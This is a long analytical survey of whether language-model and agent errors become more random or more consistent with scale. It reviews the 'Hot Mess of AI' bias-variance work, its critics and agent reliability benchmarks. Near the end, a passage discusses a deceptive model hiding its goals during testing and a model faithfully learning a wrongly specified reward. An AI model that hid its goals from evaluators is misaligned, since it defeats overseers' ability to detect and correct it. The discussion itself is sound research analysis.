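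Much of the variation in scores is due to the short tests. If AIME'24 had 500 questions with the same within-task variance, the smaller model's standard deviation would be 1.2 points instead of 4.8. On AMC'23, the error rate fell 3.4-fold from the smaller model to the larger, while the within-task variance fell about 2.1-fold. On both AIME tests the variance rose, as did the maximum variance possible at the model's mean score. Variance as a share of that maximum, which corrects for the mean, rose on two of the three tests and fell slightly on the third.

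The larger model was therefore no steadier than its higher scores would imply. But a variance estimated from ten runs can easily be off by half, so the table isn't enough evidence that variance shrank more slowly than mean performance improved.

### Reinforcement learning and the narrowing of outputs

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also reduce sampling variance without a larger model. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. This widens the gap between the scores the model gives those tokens and the scores it gives the alternatives.

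The method gets the most training signal from problems that the model solves only sometimes, because it needs both successful attempts to reinforce and failed ones to compare them with. Suppose a single number θ sets the success probability through p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Increasing θ then raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the outcome on that task.

Imagine 100 problems of which a model always solves 30, never solves 30 and solves the other 40 half the time. Training then raises the success probability on those 40 to 95%:

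| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (pass@1) | 50% | 68% |
| pass@10 | 70% | 70% |
| pass^10 | 30% | 54% |
| Within-task variance | 0.100 | 0.019 |

The error rate falls by about a third, and the variance falls by a factor of five. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) does not change, because the model still can't solve the last 30 problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning of models trained with current reinforcement learning methods was already present among samples from their base models. The range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed during training. Distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

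Hochlehnert and colleagues tested for such a loss of diversity by comparing models before and after further training. The table gives the change in percentage points on AIME'24. The first three models were trained with reinforcement learning, while S1.1-7B was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@5 | Change in pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
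| II-Thought | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| S1.1-7B | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

The researchers conclude that diversity did not consistently collapse, and DeepScaleR gained 2.2 points of pass@10 on AIME'25. On AIME'24, however, it gained a lot on single attempts and almost nothing over ten, as in the invented example. S1.1-7B gained more over ten attempts than on one, which fits the claim about distillation.

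*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks. This is plausible in principle, because learning easier problems may raise the chance of solving harder ones from almost zero to a level where training can start to work. The dispute also depends on how many attempts a model can make before a correct answer stops counting as evidence of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. A base model's success at very large k may therefore be partly luck.

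Variance depends more on whether training makes success dependable than on whether it creates new abilities. Training can initially increase variance, since a problem that goes from 10% to 50% success becomes less predictable. DeepScaleR's standard deviation on AIME'24 was 6.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the model it started from. On AMC'23, three models trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had error rates 14% to 23% lower than the base model's. The standard deviation fell from 5.7 points to between 3.4 and 3.6, which implies that within-task variance fell by about 60%. On AIME'24, however, the standard deviation fell for only two of the three. Hochlehnert and colleagues chose the best temperature for each model separately, so a lower temperature may account for some of the fall.

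The gains may not carry over to new problems. LIMR, one of these three models, scored 30.7% on AIME'24, up from the base model's 20.7%, but it scored 7.8% on AIME'25, below the base model's 8.7%.

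## Whether larger models' errors become more random

A model may give the same wrong answer on every run, or it may usually succeed and fail only occasionally. Hägele and colleagues measured how much of models' error was of each kind, and reported that on the hardest questions, larger models' errors were at least as random as those of smaller models. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that larger models' answers varied less. Both findings can be true, because variance can shrink and still make up a larger share of the remaining error if consistent errors fall faster.

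The research began with a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*. Many arguments about the dangers of superintelligent AI depend on the assumption that it would pursue one goal consistently. Sohl-Dickstein objected that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth and yet "a hot mess" of inconsistent, self-undermining behavior. For a small survey, four people listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence and six more ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because these rankings are only opinions, *The Hot Mess of AI* looked for the same pattern in models' errors.

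### The measure and the experiments

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and error-incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose a coding agent's program passes one automatic test in 24 of 30 attempts. The squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The error is their sum, 0.20, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

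The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science test GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. The variance on these tests therefore reflects both the change of examples and the randomness of sampling. They also ran coding agents 30 times on SWE-bench Verified and asked each of a set of safety questions 30 times, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives.

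The commercial models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. Their makers do not publish their sizes, so the evidence on scale comes from open-weight models, mainly the Qwen3 series with up to 32 billion parameters.

### How bias and variance changed with size

The researchers sorted the MMLU questions into five equal groups by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. They used reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty because accuracy was lower where reasoning was longer. Accuracy rose with model size, and it rose fastest on the hardest questions.

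Bias and variance, the two parts of the error, both fell as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues fitted a straight line to each on logarithmic scales. The lines for bias had similar slopes in all five groups of questions. The lines for variance were much flatter for hard questions than for easy ones, and in the hardest group variance fell more slowly than bias. Total error is the sum of the two, so it falls at a rate between theirs. Variance therefore shrank faster than total error on the easy questions and more slowly on the hardest.

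The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They found a similar pattern for Qwen3 on GPQA. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in the other four groups of questions, as RobertM (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

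Sorting questions by the length of the largest model's reasoning may bias the comparison. Longer reasoning is associated with higher variance, so the hardest group tends to include questions on which the 32-billion-parameter model in particular gives inconsistent answers. Reasoning lengths correlate across model sizes, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of the fall on easy questions, because they look like bias that never shrinks. But they would also flatten the slope for bias on those questions, where the model itself rarely makes mistakes, and the researchers found similar slopes for bias in every group.

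### Longer reasoning and more random errors

The most consistent result is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and every model. In a regression on the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were almost equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

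A second critic on LessWrong replied that comparing answers to the same question doesn't fully remove the effect of the question. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long chain could support any of them. Longer answers would then vary more, whichever model wrote them. Causation could also go the other way, since going off track may make a run longer.

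The effect of reasoning budgets supports this doubt. When the researchers raised the budget through the providers' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning made errors more random, a larger budget should have raised error-incoherence. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of its random errors.

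*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more consistent across repeated samples. This need not contradict the result on length, since reasoning could make errors more consistent overall even if a model's longest reasoning chains remain its most erratic.

Hägele and colleagues expect more capable models to fail more randomly because they will take on longer tasks. But this would not show that variance shrinks more slowly than mean performance improves on a fixed set of tasks.

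### Averaging several answers

Averaging several answers from the same model reduces the random part of its error. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, with each answer giving a probability for every option. They then averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged.

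In the example of the coding test, with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging would have this effect:

| Answers averaged | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.11 |

Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few answers, and averaging cannot bring the error below 0.04. A user with a fixed budget may therefore prefer a model whose errors are mostly random, because extra runs can remove them.

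This works only where the answers can be combined. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot average that action with others afterward. Majority voting can also make results worse, because it replaces an occasional right answer with the model's usual wrong one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites a test by Bahuguna (2026) on the GPQA-Diamond subset, in which majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for another.

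### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

The clearest difference between bias and variance came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times as strongly in one direction as in another.

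The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They read the current position as a string of digits and predicted the optimizer's next step, which they learned to do by training on 20,000 sequences of 4,096 steps. In the test, each network followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps. Part of the difference arose because the smaller networks stalled when they could no longer follow the correct path, which kept their variance low.

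The networks always chose their most likely prediction, so the variance here measures the spread across starting points, not how much repeated runs of the same task differ. RobertM also objects that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, which is different from pursuing another goal.

In reply, Sohl-Dickstein argued that patterns in small systems often extend to large ones, as the scaling laws for loss have done. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that two of the paper's three settings, the survey and the optimizer task but not the Qwen3 tests, show a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But the mixed results from language models should count for more, because the survey collected opinions and the optimizer task used networks thousands of times smaller than Qwen3-32B.

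### Why error-incoherence rises with accuracy

Graham and colleagues worked out why the logarithmic version of error-incoherence rises by default with accuracy. On the multiple-choice tests with open-weight models, each answer is a single letter, which counts as a probability of 1 for that option and 0 for the others. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replaced 0 with δ = 10⁻¹². A wrong answer then adds L = −ln δ, or about 27.6, to the error, while a right answer adds almost nothing. If p_g is the share of correct answers, the average error is (1 − p_g)L.

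The model's "average answer" in this version is a geometric mean. An option chosen in a share p of the answers gets a weight of δ^(1 − p). Since δ is tiny, even a small lead gives the most common option nearly all the weight. Let p_m be the share of answers that give this most common option. The right answer then has about δ^(1 − p_g)/δ^(1 − p_m), or δ^(p_m − p_g), of the total weight. The bias term is minus the logarithm of that figure, and the variance is the rest of the error:

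error ≈ (1 − p_g)L

bias² ≈ (p_m − p_g)L

variance ≈ (1 − p_m)L

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so the factor L cancels. Since 1 − p_m is the flip rate and 1 − p_g is the error rate, error-incoherence on these tests is approximately the flip rate divided by the error rate. When the most common answer is right, the two rates are equal, so error-incoherence is about 1 however rarely the model makes a mistake.

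The table gives all four invented examples that Graham and colleagues scored, including the two described earlier. Each example has nine answers to a three-option question. The table adds the flip rate and, for comparison, the score under the squared-error version of the measure.

| Right answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Flip rate | Error-incoherence (logarithmic) | Error-incoherence (squared) |
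|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The first two models are equally consistent, but the accurate one scores eight times as high for incoherence on the logarithmic measure. It also scores higher than a model that answers at random. Squared error ranks the accurate and random models in the same order, so changing the formula doesn't solve the problem.

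The effect also appears across a whole benchmark, where the researchers divide the summed variance by the summed error. Suppose a weak model always answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to another 40, and gets each of the other 20 right in six runs out of ten. Its error rate is 48% and its flip rate is 8%, so its error-incoherence is 0.17. A stronger model always answers 88 correctly, always misses two, and gets each of the other ten right in eight runs out of ten. Its error rate is 4% and its flip rate is 2%, so its error-incoherence is 0.50. The stronger model changes its answer a quarter as often, but its error-incoherence is three times as high, mainly because it has learned most of the questions that the weak model always got wrong.

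### Did variance shrink as fast as error?

Graham and colleagues then calculated four other measures from the original data on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3: the entropy of the answers, the flip rate, self-disagreement (how often two answers to the same question differ) and the lapse rate (how often a model misses a question it usually gets right). On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family. They also fell on GPQA, both on the full test and on its hardest fifth.

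These results are compatible with the rise in error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, the flip rate fell for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but the ratio of flip rate to error rate was higher for the largest model than for the smallest. The error rate therefore fell by a larger factor than the flip rate, so consistency improved more slowly than accuracy in these two families. For Llama 3, where error-incoherence did not rise, the flip rate fell about as fast as the error rate or faster.

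So for two families on hard questions, variance did literally lag behind the mean. Rising accuracy alone may explain the lag. In the beta model with s = 1, the ratio of flip rate to error rate rises from 0.36 at a mean score of 50% to 0.69 at 99%, even though the pattern of successes doesn't otherwise change. On the hardest questions, the observed share stayed level or rose somewhat while accuracy improved quickly. On the easier questions, it fell even as accuracy rose, which suggests that larger models became steadier than their accuracy alone would imply.

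Guessing complicates the comparison because a small model that guesses at random has an error-incoherence of about 0.94. If the smallest models guessed on many hard questions, their error-incoherence started high and had little room to rise. A more reliable test would divide each model's within-task variance by the maximum variance possible at its mean performance.

The drop in absolute variance is well supported, since several measures agree on it in all three families. Variance makes up a growing share of the remaining error only for some families on the hardest questions, and even there the trend is weak. Neither result supports the stronger claim that larger models behave more randomly than smaller ones on the same tasks.

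### Evidence from other measures of error

Variance also makes up a growing share under a different decomposition. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the log probability a model gives each token with the log probability a stronger model gives it. The average squared difference between the two equals the square of the average difference, which is the systematic part, plus the variance. Between models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the variance rose from 31% to 49% of the total, roughly doubling relative to the systematic part.

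Chakrabarti argues that bigger models are less reliable. Scaling narrowed the gap in knowledge to the stronger model at the start of a response by a factor of up to seven, but the loss of knowledge over the course of a response grew by a factor of up to 39. This claim is stronger than Hägele and colleagues' because the loss gets worse in absolute terms. However, it concerns how a response deteriorates from token to token, so it doesn't show that final answers vary more between runs.

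Other evidence suggests that errors become less random. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites 2025 research that sampled 15 answers to each question. An error counted as self-consistent if all 15 answers were wrong and matched the model's temperature-zero answer. Such errors stayed level or increased with model scale. If total error falls while these errors do not, they make up a growing share of all errors.

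Self-consistent errors are also harder to catch. Semantic entropy, a common detection method, flags a question when a model's answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors but only 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones. A bank that relies on disagreement between runs as a warning would miss self-consistent errors.

### Variance that is not incoherence

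A model can vary its answers without contradicting itself in any important way. Graham and colleagues name indifference and ambiguous questions as causes. In one earlier study, researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save and treated their choices as preferences. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so its earlier choices may have been close to arbitrary.

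To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that are either high-stakes or have an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. The 16 commercial models had an average entropy of 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. Individual models took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions.

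Fine-tuning on narrow data changed these results greatly without changing the size of the model. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws had an entropy of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question, and gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data brought two other versions, trained on politically slanted economics answers, back to the original level of entropy.

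Several of the least consistent versions had also become worse at mathematics, so lost ability may explain part of their inconsistency. The test also used questions that companies train their models to answer in a fixed way, which favors the commercial models. Still, versions of the same model differed so much that someone comparing models of different sizes can easily mistake an effect of later training for an effect of scale.

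### Random errors and misaligned goals

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the model to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

One of their reasons is that variance tends to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Another is that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems reliably optimize a fixed goal. RobertM replied that only a tiny fraction produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said this was his point, since almost every useful property takes hard work to train. The exchange leaves open whether training first instills the ability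 to pursue a goal or the right goal.

RobertM also objected that we can infer little about a model's danger from a high share of variance in its error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but it hardly ever fails and could be very capable. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be better, because any unwanted goal would vary across copies of the model and over time. Another participant argued that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, so random failures are at least weak evidence against having built one.

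This argument is weakest for a deceptive model that hides its goals during testing. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model's errors would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. But it would do so only once it acted on its goals. Until then, its measured errors could be ordinary mistakes, which would not reveal the hidden goal.

One author has since agreed that the word "coherence" caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The authors' revised blog post describes the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

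The paper also describes a case in which scale would make errors less random. If developers reward the wrong behavior, a model that learns perfectly from that reward will make the same unwanted choice every time. Better learning reduces variance and departures from the training objective but does not correct the objective, so the errors that remained in a very capable model would be mostly systematic.

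## Consistency of AI agents across repeated runs

AI agents take many actions on each task, and the coding agents that Hägele and colleagues tested made more random errors in runs with more actions. In the most detailed study of repeated agent runs, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton concluded that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. But the study's overall reliability score varies mainly with how well agents judge their own chances of being right, not with whether they get the same result twice. When variance is corrected for accuracy, the study's most accurate agents are more consistent than most of the others on GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool use. A study from October 2026 found a much larger difference in the same direction.

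### Why runs of an agent diverge

Unlike a model answering a single question from a fixed prompt, an agent works from a prompt that changes as it goes, because the prompt includes the results of its earlier actions. If two runs of a research agent begin with slightly different search terms, the searches return different pages, which lead to different follow-up searches. By the tenth step, the model is reading a different prompt in each run. Things outside the model vary too. A website may fail to load in one run, and in τ-bench another language model plays the customer, who may phrase the same complaint differently each time.

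Rabanser and colleagues found that agents took similar actions each time they repeated a task, but varied more in the order of those actions. On GAIA, similarity between runs ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order, where 1 means identical.

Variation in an agent's route matters most when it changes the result. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, running each model three times on each procedure. In 30.6% of the 876 model-procedure pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps left out of a failed run were carried out in at least one of the model's other two runs of the same procedure, which suggests that many failures were lapses rather than a lack of knowledge.

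More steps also give an agent more chances to notice and correct a mistake, so its results need not vary more than those of a single answer. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models on 90 online service failures, asking which component was to blame. In one setup, the model received a prepared package of evidence and answered in a single call. In two others, it worked as an agent, querying the data or writing its own analysis code. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the agents solved more cases at least once without clearly varying more between attempts. The single call failed all three attempts in 26% of cases, compared with 14–16% for the agents, while the share of cases solved in only some attempts was similar across the three setups, at 30–36%.

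### What the Princeton study tested

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. They used 165 GAIA questions, each with one checkable answer, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that other researchers had verified. They ran each agent five times on every task, with the temperature set to zero where possible. Reasoning models don't have that setting, so they ran with their defaults.

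In further runs, the researchers tested the agents under changed conditions. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail at random with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The table shows four of the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, with scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

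| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Confidence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but these two were no more reliable on GAIA.

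The researchers published an earlier version in February 2026, but its GAIA results are not comparable with the current ones. An audit found that agents could get the correct answers from a file stored with the task, through a file path that revealed the benchmark's name, or from websites that host copies of GAIA. The researchers blocked all three routes. They also added a missing software component whose absence had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers accuracy but makes an agent look more consistent, because the agent fails those tasks on every run.

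### What the reliability score measures

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency measures whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions, and use similar amounts of time and money, with equal weight for each. Robustness compares accuracy under tool faults, changed formats and paraphrases with accuracy under normal conditions. Predictability, as the researchers define it, is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

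Outcome consistency, or whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score. An agent that improved its outcome consistency from 0.70 to 1.00 would gain about 0.03 overall.

In the table, the most reliable agent leads the least accurate one by 0.18. Confidence ratings account for 0.14 of this lead, consistency for 0.03, and robustness for less than 0.01.

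Robustness scores have little room to rise. The tool-fault score is an agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1, and the least accurate agent already scores 1.00. An agent that solves few tasks can still score high if it solves the same few when a tool breaks.

The confidence score, by contrast, can rise with accuracy alone. It is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is always fully confident has a gap of 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its score equals its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, so does its confidence score, even though its stated confidence is no more informative than before.

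The overall score may be useful to a company that wants a single measure of several kinds of problems. But most of the score measures things other than variance between runs, so it can't show whether that variance shrinks as fast as the error rate. The relevant part is outcome consistency, and the researchers have changed how they calculate it.

### The correction to outcome consistency

The February version was meant to measure how mixed an agent's results on a task were. It divided the variance of the five runs by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. For pass-or-fail results, the largest possible variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of successful runs. The researchers estimated the variance with a standard formula for small samples, which gives 5/4 × p(1 − p) for five runs. The ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed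 results, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. That made the score −0.25, which the program raised to 0. Tasks with five identical outcomes scored 1.

The February measure was thus the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The τ-bench scores in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* fit this pattern. They are all multiples of 1/26, so a score of 0.77 means 20 unanimous tasks out of 26. In *New Paper*, their blog post on the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave outcome consistency as 30% to 75%, figures best read as shares of unanimous tasks.

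Four readers noticed the mistake. The current formula is (2p − 1)², which gives a smooth scale:

| Successes in five runs | February score | Current score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The scale became smooth because the researchers now divide by 0.25 whatever the success rate. According to the dashboard, the small-sample formula caused the problem, but replacing that formula alone would have made the ratio exactly 1 for every mixed task and left the score at 0.

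The February version of outcome consistency was meant to separate consistency from ability, but agents that nearly always fail also score high on the current version. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solves 12.9% of tasks and the most accurate 79.2%, and both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

The published scores are enough to correct for this. One minus the score is four times the observed variance, and with five runs the observed variance is on average four fifths of the true variance. The true within-task variance is therefore about 0.31 × (1 − score). Dividing this by mean × (1 − mean) gives the variance as a fraction of the maximum possible at the agent's accuracy. The table shows the results for all 15 agents on GAIA, averaged within three groups.

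| Accuracy on GAIA | Agents | Error rate | Outcome consistency | Within-task variance | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–34% | 7 | 72% | 0.71 | 0.092 | 0.46 |
| 47–63% | 4 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.092 | 0.38 |
| 69–79% | 4 | 26% | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.27 |

The most accurate agents were more consistent across runs than their higher accuracy alone would imply. Variance as a share of its maximum fell from 0.46 in the bottom group to 0.27 in the top group. Raw variance fell only 1.8-fold, while the error rate fell 2.8-fold, because agents that usually fail have little room to vary.

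There are exceptions. One agent with 25.7% accuracy had a share of only 0.29, while GPT-5.5, with 62.8% accuracy, had a share of 0.54.

The τ-bench results are less clear. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* report accuracies of 60.3% and 79.5%, so the error rate fell by almost half between the two models. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829, which implies that within-task variance fell by a sixth. As a share of the maximum possible at each model's accuracy, that variance rose from 27% to 33%. Consistency therefore lagged behind accuracy even after this correction, but the finding rests on very little data. If one of the 26 tasks changed from five identical outcomes to a three–two split, the consistency score would move by 0.037, more than the difference between the models.

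### Are smaller models more consistent?

Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes them vary more from run to run.

That explanation fits differences in the order of actions better than differences in outcome. An agent that can reach the right answer by five routes will score lower on similarity of actions, even if it succeeds every time. The consistency score weights similarity of actions and outcomes equally, so a larger model can score lower without being less dependable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied routes can be useful and suggest leaving similarity of actions out of the score in those cases.

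Smaller models may also look consistent because they fail more often. The study gives the same explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones.

Temperature settings also differed between models. GPT-4o mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, could run at temperature zero, which removes nearly all sampling variance. Reasoning models kept their default settings, so they still sampled tokens at random. Because most of the newer and more accurate models are reasoning models, this difference may hide some of the improvement in consistency over time. It also makes the older models look steadier than they would at their usual settings.

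The study also cannot isolate the effect of size. Its small models include several older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the models come from three companies with different training methods. Comparing small and large models therefore partly means comparing older models with newer ones, or one company's models with another's. A fair test would use several sizes from one series, trained in the same way and run at the same temperature.

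### Does enough ability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can correctly report full confidence every time. They compare this to fairness, which is still worth measuring in classifiers that make errors, even though a classifier that never errs can't treat one group worse than another.

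They reply that the objection holds only near perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it. Below that level, two agents can be equally accurate and still differ in how consistently they fail. In *AeroCopilotBench*, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash succeeded in 58.9% and 59.4% of runs, but qwen3.7-max passed all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and gemini-3.5-flash on only 42.5%. Choosing between them by mean score would therefore slightly favor the less consistent model.

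The accuracy an agent needs depends on its use. In the blog post, the researchers say they think that even a 1% rate of unpredictable errors is too high for agents that act alone where mistakes are serious. They would want such agents to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before they stopped worrying about consistency, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can accept much lower accuracy. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may be a good assistant but still be unfit to handle refunds unsupervised.

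The reply gives a good reason to measure consistency, but it doesn't establish that consistency lags behind accuracy. Consistency can provide information that accuracy doesn't and still improve as fast or faster. The GAIA figures support a weaker form of the objection. More capable agents tended to have steadier results well before accuracy approached 100%, but there were too many exceptions to infer consistency from accuracy or the reverse.

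The researchers point out that if the slow progress in their February results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

### A stronger model with much less variance

Bi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that consistency does not generally lag behind mean performance. They ran their two agents three times on every case with GPT-6 Luna, then again with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Both models used the same tools, instructions and medium reasoning effort.

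| Measure | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agent that queries the data | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, agent that writes analysis code | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| Cases solved in some runs but not all | 32–36% | 7–8% |

The share of cases solved in all three runs rose from about half with Luna to about 80% with Sol, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Most of the gain in accuracy came from cases that Luna solved sometimes and Sol solved every time.

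With three runs per case, the within-task variance is a third of the share of mixed cases. It therefore fell from about 0.11 to about 0.025, a factor of four to five, while the error rate fell by a factor of 2.0 to 2.4. In this comparison, variance shrank about twice as fast as the mean improved. Most of the drop remains after correcting for the mean, since variance also fell from about half to about a fifth of the maximum possible at each error rate.

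Benchmark scores also varied more with Luna than with Sol. Three runs of the code-writing agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% with Luna, but between 86.7% and 87.8% with Sol. A researcher who ran each agent once with Luna could easily have ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

Bi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model "mainly improves reliability". Their results support this well for the two models they tested, but these are a single pair from one company. Sol is both newer and more capable, so the result concerns general ability rather than scale. The task may also favor a large drop in variance, because nearly every case has a single cause and the data always contain the evidence for it, whereas a GAIA agent depends on what it happens to find on the web.

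Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that more capable agents vary more because they know more routes to a solution. Sol took fewer actions than Luna and examined less of the system, yet it identified the cause more often. Luna looked at the true cause in nearly as many cases as Sol but more often failed to recognize it.

### How often a solved task stays solved

Other studies have run only one agent repeatedly, or have reported only the share of tasks passed every time. They can't establish how variance changes with scale, but they do show how misleading a single run can be.

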